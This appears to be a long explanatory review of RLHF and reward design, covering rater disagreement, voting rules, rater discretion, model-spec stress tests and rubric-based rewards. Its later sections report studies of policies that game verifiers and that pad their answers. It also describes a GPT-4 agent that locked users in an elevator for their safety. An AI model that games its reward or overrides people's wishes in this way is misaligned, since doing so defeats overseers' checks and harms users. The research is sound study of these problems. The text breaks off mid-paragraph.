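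Comparisons alone also can't determine the size of the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. If two answers' means differ by 1 and the standard deviation of that difference is 1, about 84% of raters should prefer the better answer, and the same is true if both numbers are 2. Fang and colleagues prove that two extra labels per response solve the problem, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. They report better reward models and policies on four datasets with diverging preferences. But they generated those labels with other reward models and model judges, whose biases could affect the results.

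A mean and a variance also can't show whether raters fall into two groups with very different scores, as they may for a divisive answer. *Diffusion Reward Models* describes a model that can represent any distribution of scores. It generates many sample scores for a response by gradually removing random noise, a method borrowed from image generation. Wang, He and colleagues report that the samples show more separate peaks as human disagreement grows, and that policies trained with their model perform better. The work appeared only in September 2026, so others have had little time to check it.

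Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, train a model judge to state what share of people would prefer a response. For each recorded vote, the judge's reward is 1 minus the squared difference between its stated share and the vote, which counts as 1 or 0. If 70% of people prefer the response, the judge gets an average reward of 0.79 for stating 70% and 0.70 for stating 100%, and stating the true share always gives the highest average. This works with a single vote per pair. For both of the judges tested, training this way on 50,000 pairs with one vote each gave more accurate predictions than ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. However, the votes came from a language model that the researchers had told to adopt various personas. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can learn a spread of opinion, but not whether personas disagree as people do.

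### Separate rewards and explicit voting rules

Developers can learn a separate reward for each group or user instead of predicting the spread for everyone. Fang and colleagues describe methods that do this using demographic details, group membership or information about individual users. A reward for low-income applicants could then give higher scores to answers that mention the grant, even if a reward for everyone did not.

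Training a separate reward model for each group requires knowing which groups the raters and users belong to, which raises problems of privacy and stereotyping. It also leaves less data for each model. Dividing 10,000 comparisons among 20 groups would leave each group 500, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Sharing most of the model between groups would help, but it would also carry over some of the majority's preferences.

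People within a group also disagree. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians, who split 49% to 48% on whether to keep privileges for Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and indigenous groups. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported keeping them. A single reward for Malay users would still override the views of a large minority. A separate reward for each user would avoid this, but it could reward agreement with that user's false beliefs. Ratings would also provide little information for training it if the user scores the same reply anywhere from 10 to 100.

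Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, recommend choosing deliberately how to pool feedback, using voting theory. They cite early attempts to do this for RLHF, including one by Ge and colleagues (2024). Their paper argues for a research programme and doesn't test a system. It includes an example with 23 voters: 4 rank the options A, B, C; 4 rank them A, C, B; 9 rank them B, C, A; 4 rank them C, A, B; and 2 rank them C, B, A.

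| Voting rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place, one for each second | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | Remove the option with the fewest first places, then repeat | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Follow the head-to-head majorities, dropping the narrowest if they form a loop | B, C, A |

Each option wins under one of the rules. In this example, one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, so following the majority on every pair gives no consistent order.

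Voting theory can't provide a perfect rule either. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings meets all of a few reasonable conditions. The method should accept any set of rankings and produce a consistent order. If everyone prefers A to B, the result should rank A above B. The order of A and B should depend only on how people compare those two. No single voter should always get their way. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual response is to relax the condition about comparing only A and B, which Borda count broke when C's presence put B ahead of A. Every rule that meets the other conditions will break this one for some sets of rankings, but which sets depends on the rule. A rule that always picks a Condorcet winner when there is one would have chosen A.

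These rules are harder to apply to chatbots than to elections because voters all consider the same candidates, while RLHF raters typically compare just two of countless possible responses. A developer would have to collect more votes on the same responses or trust a model to predict the missing ones. Conitzer and colleagues also discuss rules that select several answers, which a chatbot could combine into an overview, and rules that assign probabilities so that a controversial question doesn't always get the same reply. An overview takes longer to read, however, and many raters already disagree about how long a response should be.

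### Whose view should count

Even a perfect prediction of everyone's opinion doesn't determine what a policy should say. In the college example, suppose the developer knows that mentioning the grant makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit and the other 20% better off by 20 units. The policy would mention the grant if it maximised average value, but not if it followed the majority. It would also leave the grant out under the pessimistic rule that worked well against jailbreaks, because the worst individual result of mentioning it is a loss.

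A rule that protects the worst-off group also requires a starting point for each group, which rating data can't settle. If high-income students start at 50 units and low-income students at 10, mentioning the grant raises the worst-off group from 10 to 30. If the developer instead measures only changes and sets both starting points to zero, high-income students become the worst-off group because they lose a unit, and the rule leaves the grant out.

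The choice of raters affects the outcome before any voting rule applies. The grant loses the vote because the raters are the company's customers, most of whom have high incomes. It might win easily among the people who would benefit most from such a chatbot. Conitzer and colleagues suggest starting from everyone a system affects, then drawing a representative sample or letting people elect representatives. Developers have more often recruited raters through crowdwork platforms and contractors, such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI.

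Cleaning the data can change whose view counts too. The first public release of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with high disagreement. Removing inconsistent raters can also favor one view. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model. It would produce a stricter one, and a developer who filtered only to reduce noise might not notice the change.

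## What raters decide when written principles conflict or are silent

A developer can try to settle raters' disagreements in advance by writing principles for them to follow. These principles narrow raters' choices but leave some *rater discretion*, the room a rater has to decide when the principles conflict or give no answer.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired, has trouble concentrating and asks why. The raters have three principles: be accurate, refer people to experts and reduce patients' anxiety. The table paraphrases three possible replies and gives one plausible reading of how well each follows the principles.

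| Reply | Accurate | Refers to a doctor | Reassuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a doctor now, as you may have depression, diabetes or even a brain tumour | Yes | Yes | No |
| See a doctor, who I'm sure will quickly make you feel better | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| You're definitely healthy, so relax and get enough sleep | No | No | Very |

A rater who cares most about accuracy picks the first reply, and one who cares most about reassurance picks the last. A rater who puts referral first chooses between the first two replies based on whether accuracy or reassurance comes second.

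Suppose raters compare the first two replies, and 60% choose the second, reassuring one because they rank reassurance above accuracy. The reassuring reply's reward is then higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the base policy gives both replies the same probability, training at a pressure of $\lambda=10$ makes the reassuring reply about 58 times as likely as the blunt one. The policy now behaves as if a written principle ranked reassurance above accuracy, although none did.

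### Consensus, conflict and indifference

Buyl and colleagues sort pairs of responses into three cases. In a *consensus*, at least one principle favours one response and none favours the other. In a *conflict*, two principles favour different responses. For example, "Take an aspirin" may be favoured by a principle of helpfulness, while "See a doctor" is favoured by a principle of referring people to experts. In a case of *indifference*, no principle favours either response, so the rater can choose for any reason or none.

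They then measure how raters use their discretion:

- *Arbitrariness* is how often a rater goes against a consensus.
- *Supremacy* is how often a rater sides with one principle over another when the two conflict.
- *Priority* is a score for each principle, fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula so that the difference between two scores predicts how often each principle wins.
- *Discrepancy* is roughly the share of pairs of principles that two raters rank in opposite orders. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half of the pairs.

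The researchers applied these measures to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another dataset of human safety judgements. They used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which members of the public helped write rules for a chatbot. GPT-4o judged which response, if either, each principle favoured.

The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In HH-RLHF, raters usually favored rejecting conspiracy theories and cruelty and avoiding racism and sexism. They usually decided against being helpful, obeying the user and protecting free speech, though no principle won or lost every time.

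The low priority of free speech mostly shows that these raters followed their instructions. Anthropic had asked them to choose the more harmless reply, and the free speech principle opposes censorship even of "potentially harmful or offensive content". Buyl and colleagues instead see the low priority as a sign that training neglects fundamental rights.

When the principles agreed on the better response, raters still chose the other one in 28.9% of HH-RLHF pairs and 14.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The raters weren't working from these 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let its raters rely on their own intuitions about what was harmful. The principles also counted as agreeing when only one supported a response and the other 20 supported neither. And it was GPT-4o that judged which response each principle supported.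 When GPT-4o chose between the responses itself, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which mainly shows that it agreed with its own judgements.

Some of the 28.9% is probably ordinary error. Two reward models that the researchers trained on the HH-RLHF choices went against the consensus in about 22% of pairs, less often than the raters did, perhaps because training averaged out some of the raters' mistakes.

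### Whether models copy raters' priorities

The table shows how much models' rankings of the principles differed from the human raters'. The researchers trained the reward models on the raters' choices, then used those models to train the two policies.

| Model | Discrepancy on HH-RLHF | Discrepancy on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 14% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B reward model | 21% | 16% |
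| Llama-3 8B policy, before → after RLHF | 69% → 71% | 51% → 52% |
| Mistral 7B policy, before → after RLHF | 39% → 44% | 42% → 48% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |

The reward models reproduced much of the raters' ranking, although their training data contained only choices and no principles. Reinforcement learning with those reward models brought neither policy closer to the raters. The policies' discrepancies rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error.

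Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to pass human priorities on to a policy. They measured a policy's priorities by asking it which of two existing responses was better, so their test doesn't establish this for the responses the policy writes itself. Because RLHF trains a policy to write responses rather than judge them, a policy could learn to write what raters like and still be a poor judge. The Llama-3 policies went against the consensus in 48–67% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%, which suggests that they were poor judges.

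Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, explains why a fixed set of responses can be misleading when principles conflict. A policy might ask a clarifying question, refuse or give a tentative answer, and a test that offers two ready-made replies can't measure how often it does each. Comparing the responses the policy writes before and after RLHF would better test whether priorities carry over.

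### How labelling instructions change what earns a reward

Developers can also tell raters which principle comes first. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI told raters labelling InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI reversed this order for the final evaluations, putting truthfulness and harmlessness first.

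Suppose a user asks for five novels by an author who wrote only three. One response lists the three and invents two more, while the other lists the three and explains that there are no more. A rater who puts helpfulness first might prefer the full list, while one who puts truthfulness first should prefer the shorter one. If enough raters choose the full list during training, the policy learns to invent titles and then loses points in the evaluation for behavior that its reward encouraged.

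As an exception, the evaluation instructions told raters to choose the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a "high stakes domain" such as medical or legal advice. If the tired user's question counts as medical advice, the exception does not allow raters to choose a more helpful but less accurate reply. The novels case is less clear because the rater has to decide whether two invented titles make a list only "slightly" less truthful. OpenAI acknowledged that these trade-offs could be difficult and told raters to use their "best judgment".

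All 19 raters who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, but such instructions can still leave many individual choices open.

OpenAI also influenced these choices by selecting raters partly on how well their rankings matched those of its researchers, aiming for roughly 75% agreement. Some of the researchers' priorities could therefore enter the data without appearing in the instructions. Raters could mark a tie when they found two outputs equally good, but OpenAI dropped ties from the reward model's training. The reward model still scored both outputs, so their ranking depended on what it had learned from other comparisons.

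Another approach is to ask raters about one principle at a time. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that Anthropic did this for helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters then don't have to weigh the two against each other, but a reward model trained on both sets of data still combines them, and their relative weight depends partly on how much of each the developer includes.

### Raters compared with judges

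Buyl and colleagues compare raters with judges, who also have to apply general principles to cases nobody foresaw. They draw on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who distinguished rules from principles. A rule either applies or doesn't, whereas a principle has a weight, and a judge may have to balance it against others. Both judges and raters must also treat similar cases alike while allowing for differences between them.

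Raters are less accountable than judges. Judges usually explain their decisions, and the losing side can often appeal. A rater typically submits a choice without giving reasons, and the people who will use the policy cannot challenge that choice.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) lists other legal safeguards that AI training mostly lacks. In the United States, for example, federal law overrides conflicting state law. Courts follow earlier rulings and use established guides to reading statutes, and they can consult records of what legislators intended or strike down a law that is too vague.

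Precedents develop gradually, which gives courts time to correct them, but a deployed policy can repeat a mistake learned from raters in millions of conversations. A single rater still has much less power than a judge, because each choice is one of thousands and other raters may choose differently. A tendency that many raters share is more dangerous. Appeals against individual choices would be a poor way to find it, since each choice might look reasonable on its own. A better way is to count which principle prevails across thousands of conflicts, as Buyl and colleagues do.

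Razeghi wants developers to record the reasons for such decisions, as do Buyl and colleagues. These records could help distinguish a careless click from a considered preference for reassurance over accuracy. But reasons take time to write, and the ones people state aren't always their real ones.

### Testing published behaviour specifications

People and model judges can assess responses against a published behaviour specification such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior".

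Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested how well the April 2025 version handled hard cases. They had models write more than 410,000 requests, each setting two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs.

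Twelve models, including five from OpenAI, answered the requests. The researchers scored how strongly each response favoured each value, and used the spread of scores to find requests on which the models disagreed. Three model judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then assessed whether the OpenAI models' responses complied with the Model Spec. A response failed if at least two judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

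| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | Requests on which they disagreed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model failed | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five failed | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that if five very different responses all fail, the specification is probably at fault. They found that some requests exposed contradictions, where complying would break a safety rule but refusing would break the instruction to assume the user's best intentions. In other cases the specification was silent. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused, but the judges found every response compliant.

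But a shared failure doesn't always mean the document is at fault. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. According to Zhang and colleagues, this broke the Model Spec's rule about presenting views from across the spectrum of opinion, and the document included a similar example in which the model should comply. If they are right, the guidance was fairly clear and the models hadn't learned to follow it. The requests were also designed to be difficult, so these rates don't show how often the Model Spec fails in ordinary use.

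The judges' disagreements are more direct evidence that the text leaves room for interpretation. Pairs of judges agreed on 68–77% of responses, and the overall kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model provided one. One judge, o3, found that the response complied because it contained no false statements. Another, Claude 4 Sonnet, found that leaving out two well-established theories broke the requirement to be factually accurate. OpenAI could settle the question with clearer wording, but it would first have to decide whether such omissions are acceptable.

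OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since this test, so the failure rates may not apply to the current version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update on 18 August 2026 that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The first change addresses cases like the user who believes that muscle turns into fat. It could make judgements on such cases more consistent, but the notes don't report a test of this.

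He and colleagues tested 56 shorter rules, adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, by asking five open models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. This measure is sensitive, because if each model independently departed from the usual verdict only 13% of the time, at least one of the five would disagree in about half of the cases. But for some rules, including one that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed on more than 85% of the conversations.

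### Would more detailed rules help?

Razeghi argues that adding rules can't eliminate interpretation. Even a clear principle leaves open which facts matter, how broadly to read it and how much weight to give it. Another rule can settle some of these questions, but someone still has to decide whether that rule applies.

For example, He and colleagues told GPT-4 to operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which are strictly ranked. The first forbids a robot to harm people or, through inaction, let them come to harm, and the second tells it to obey orders that don't conflict with the first. When a couple who seemed unaware of a deadly epidemic asked to go to the lobby, the model decided to lock them in the elevator for their safety. The ranking put preventing harm before obedience, but GPT-4 still had to decide whether confinement was itself a harm.

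Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles reduces the number of cases where none applies but probably increases the number where two conflict. Making principles narrower removes some conflicts but leaves more cases that no principle covers.

Better wording can still greatly reduce disagreement. He and colleagues had one model judge replies using 12 different ways of reading each rule, then had another model rewrite the five rules that produced the most disagreement. Average disagreement on those rules had been between 0.27 and 0.41, on a scale from 0 (complete agreement) to 1 (an even split). After the rewriting, it was between 0.02 and 0.10 on conversations that the rewriting process hadn't used.

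Some of that agreement may have come from changing what the rules require. One rule originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The rewritten version requires only that it not "promote or condone" them. A pasta recipe clearly satisfies the new version, but it is hard to say whether it satisfies the old one. The new version also permits a neutral account of torture, which the old one arguably didn't. A rule that every possible response satisfied would produce perfect agreement but have no effect on training. Most of the people who checked the final versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues accept that their method doesn't guarantee that a rewritten rule matches what its author intended.

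Telling all judges to read a rule narrowly, or all to read it broadly, can make them more consistent without changing the rule's text. In a separate test on the five rules that most divided the panel of five models, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no guidance on interpretation. But narrow and broad readings can lead to opposite verdicts, so a developer who chooses one is also deciding what the rule requires.

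Razeghi is right that some interpretation will always remain, but he doesn't show how much of it developers could remove. Guidance that changes only some raters' judgments can still have a large effect on a policy. If 55% of raters prefer the reassuring reply to the tired user, and a new instruction reduces that to 45%, strong optimisation will push the policy towards the accurate reply instead.

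Removing discretion also has a drawback. If a developer tells raters always to prefer replies that send people with health questions to a doctor, and every rater complies, the reward model's training data will contain no disagreement with the rule. Even moderate optimisation could then teach the policy to send someone with a paper cut to a doctor. Raters free to use their judgement could have marked that reply down. Strict rules are most useful when the developer knows what a good response looks like and the same kind of case comes up often. In less familiar cases, it is safer to leave raters some discretion and check regularly which principles they favour.

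## Written rubrics compared with learned reward models

Written principles leave raters to decide how to weigh them. Developers can remove that step by making the written criteria the reward. They attach a rubric to each prompt and fix the weights in advance, and a verifier, usually a language model, answers yes or no for each criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

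$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the verifier finds that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a longer rubric doesn't raise the maximum reward.

The table applies an invented rubric to three answers to the earlier question about whether muscle turns into fat. The weights come from Gunjal and colleagues, who labelled each criterion essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall (0.9). They word pitfalls positively, so an answer earns the credit by avoiding the fault.

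| Criterion | Weight | Answer that agrees with the user | Short correction | Long correction with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that muscle doesn't turn into fat | 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that unused muscle shrinks and that fat builds up separately | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests a way to keep muscle | 0.3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Avoids endorsing the user's mistaken belief | 0.9 | No | Yes | Yes |
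| Reward | | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The rubric fixes the problem that human ratings caused on this question. When 55% of raters preferred agreement, the learned reward was 0.20 higher for agreement than for the correction. The rubric scores the correction 0.79 higher than agreement, regardless of what raters prefer. This works only because the person who wrote the rubric knew the right answer.

The long answer also includes the false claim that muscle disappears within a week of the last workout. No criterion covers that claim, so the answer still gets the highest reward. A more careful verifier wouldn't fix this, because the omission is in the rubric.

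The verifier can also make mistakes. Suppose the agreeing answer says that unused muscle shrinks and becomes fat. The second criterion requires two things and the answer supplies only one, but the verifier might mistakenly give credit anyway. The reward would then rise from 0.10 to 0.34.

A reward gap as small as the one between the two corrections can have a large effect on training. Most developers who train on rubrics use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If half of the answers score 0.90 and half score 1.00, the adjusted rewards are −1 and +1, the same as if half scored 0.10 and half scored 0.90. Once a policy has learned to correct the user, training can push it towards the padded answer as strongly as it earlier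 pushed it towards the correction.

### Gains over unguided scoring

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria for about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions, using reference answers as a guide. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy using two scoring methods, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In *explicit* scoring, the judge assessed each criterion separately and a formula added up the results. In *implicit* scoring, the judge used the whole rubric to give the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

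Implicit scoring did best overall. Compared with training on the same judge's marks without a rubric, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question. However, implicit scoring loses some of a rubric's transparency because the judge again decides how much each criterion counts.

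A smaller experiment on HealthBench helps to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

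Giving the judge a reference answer and no rubric produced about two thirds of the best rubric's gain. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubrics significantly outperformed the reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. The stronger result is that a good reference answer and a rubric based on it work better than the reference answer alone.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the final HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes during training could have benefited from them again in the evaluation. This is less of a concern for the improvement on GPQA-Diamond, whose questions have known answers. Both comparisons were with a model judge without a rubric, not with a reward model trained on people's choices.

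### When the verifier is wrong

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, measures how much a policy gains from a verifier's mistakes. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model four times, once for each combination of question type (medical or science) and verifier (weak or strong). GPT-4o-mini was the weak verifier, and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, was the strong one.

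To check the verifiers, a panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed with it on 92% of the criteria in each field.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria the verifier had just begun to credit and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

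| Subject | New credits that were wrong, weak verifier | New credits that were wrong, strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

These rates are much higher than before training, when the weak verifier wrongly credited about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria. Those earlier figures cover all criteria, whereas the table covers only those the policy had just gained. Training reinforces any answer that scores well, even if the score is a mistake. The panel's scores levelled off while the weak verifier's kept rising, so a growing share of the apparent progress was false.

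The problem persisted when the researchers repeated the medical experiment with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave the larger policies higher scores, but the share of wrong new credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The damage also appeared on an outside benchmark, HealthBench. With the weak verifier, the medical policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

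The researchers used models to sort 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36% of cases, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, as in the muscle example. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer had implied or left out. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific point required. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A developer who switches to a better verifier should therefore expect fewer errors, but of the same kinds.

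The panel can be wrong too. The researchers compared all the models with medical experts on about 3,200 judgements, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the strong verifier 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. The strong verifier agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of its "wrong" credits may be reasonable readings that the panel didn't share. But the answers came from older models that hadn't trained against these verifiers. A verifier that does well on ordinary answers may do much worse on answers that training has favoured because the verifier wrongly credits them.

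Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so the researchers propose a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample some answers, and calculate how much less probable those answers would be without the rubric. As this gap shrinks, the policy answers more as if it had the rubric, even when it doesn't. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak verifier's reward was not a useful warning sign because it kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

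The same measurements show that the policy learned little of the rubrics' content. On medical questions, the panel scored the original model at 0.75 with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. Without the rubric in its prompt, the policy never scored above 0.38 during training with the weak verifier.

### When the rubric leaves something out

To look for omissions, the researchers compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier to answers from the same model before this training. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. The table shows the panel's average scores without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

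| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A better verifier reduced the drop in the overall mark. In a similar comparison, the mark fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak verifier and by 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the best case, science with the strong verifier, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model.

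The researchers suspect that the remaining decline comes from what the rubrics reward. They classified almost 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded being correct or avoiding a fault. A rubric writer can list the symptoms an answer should mention, but not every way it might mislead.

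The share of "include this" criteria that the policy's answers met accordingly rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for correctness and avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The effect was clearest for safety disclaimers, where the share of criteria met rose from 26% to 60%.

Longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the "include this" criteria tended to have more errors, but the proportion of their claims that were wrong hardly changed. The panel's mark for factual correctness depended on the number of errors, so an answer three times as long would get a lower mark even if each sentence were just as reliable. The number of errors may well matter more than the proportion to a patient who acts on one false sentence.

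These correlations fit the researchers' explanation but don't prove it. A direct test would be to retrain the policy with more weight on avoiding faults. The researchers tested the trained policy on HealthBench questions, whose rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on correctness and avoiding faults, and its overall score fell by only 0.24 points. But they had trained the policy on the original rubrics, so this result doesn't show that training on better-balanced ones would produce a better policy.

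The judges that preferred the original model were also models. They didn't have the rubric, but they were instructed to treat padding as a fault and to mark a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. People might have chosen differently, since raters on Arena preferred the longer response 57% of the time. The study shows that a policy can improve by a rubric's standard while getting worse by another reasonable one. It doesn't show whether a learned reward would have done better or worse than the rubrics, because it didn't include a policy trained on human ratings.

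### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric scores the policy on the same criteria at every training step, so a shortcut that works once will keep working. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random subset of each rubric's criteria, typically 30–50%, at each step. It scores all the answers to a prompt with the same shortened rubric, so their rewards remain comparable.

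The method makes rewards less reliable for an answer that depends on one criterion. Suppose one answer is 1 point ahead of its group because of a single criterion, and another is 0.1 points ahead on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of staying in the rubric, both answers lead by 0.5 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 0.5 for the first answer and 0.16 for the second. Yang and colleagues offer this argument as intuition and don't claim to have proved that it explains their results.

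Researchers trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them on outside benchmarks. Without dropout of rubric criteria, the largest policy (8 billion parameters) reached 31.2% on hard HealthBench questions near step 240, then averaged 28.2% over steps 400–600, even though the training judge's scores kept rising throughout. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the later average to 30.1%. On questions about scientific research, it raised the later average from 50.4% to 57.4%. Across three policy sizes, the largest gains were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science.

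Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On the science questions, the policy lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. The policy without dropout peaked at 67.5%, so stopping there would have helped far more than training on with dropout, if the developer had known when to stop. Dropout also can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. Another repair, which gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers, did worse on HealthBench than no repair.

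*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the rubrics during training. First, GPT-4.1 writes a good reference answer to each prompt, and two other models check it. At each training step, a model judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with the reference. If the answer has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a new one. Otherwise, the judge looks for the most important difference in quality between the two answers and turns it into a sharper criterion.

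In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only that the output be a script. The policy produced Python code, so the judge added a criterion requiring a broadcast script, not a programming script. In another, the policy answered an Arabic prompt in a mix of Arabic and Chinese characters, so the judge added a criterion about keeping to one language.

New criteria of this sort act as vetoes. An answer that fails one of ten equally weighted ordinary criteria loses a tenth of its reward, but an answer that fails a veto loses all of it, so a mistaken veto does more harm than a mistake on an ordinary criterion. Reference answers greatly help the judge avoid such mistakes. People agreed with 99.1% of its decisions about exploitation when it had a reference answer, but only 67.1% when it didn't.

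With fixed rubrics, the policy's win rate against the reference answers peaked around step 100 and then fell. Adding two general criteria against exploitation delayed the decline until about step 220. With revised rubrics, the win rate was still rising at step 300 and reached 47%. However, a criterion added to close a loophole affects training only when the same prompt comes up again, about 94 steps later. Until then, the policy can still use the loophole on similar prompts.

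### Closing loopholes before training

Developers can also look for loopholes in a rubric before they use it. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a poor answer that meets every criterion, a second confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric until the answer no longer gets the full reward. The process runs for up to seven rounds. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only whether the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but puts it in Asia would get the full reward, so the revised rubric also checks the city's location.

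Across nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences, the repaired rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly by a model and 74.0% for the best rival method. The researchers also report that policies trained on the repaired rubrics performed best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method can find only defects that one model proposes and another identifies, so it reduces omissions, but a policy may still find others.

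Some exploits work because the verifier accepts an answer's claims about itself. In October 2026, Wang, Shi and colleagues reported an extreme example in *OPD Before RL*. Their policy first learned to imitate answers from a larger model that could see the rubrics and was instructed to maximise its score. They then trained the policy by reinforcement learning on science questions, with the model Qwen3-32B as the judge.

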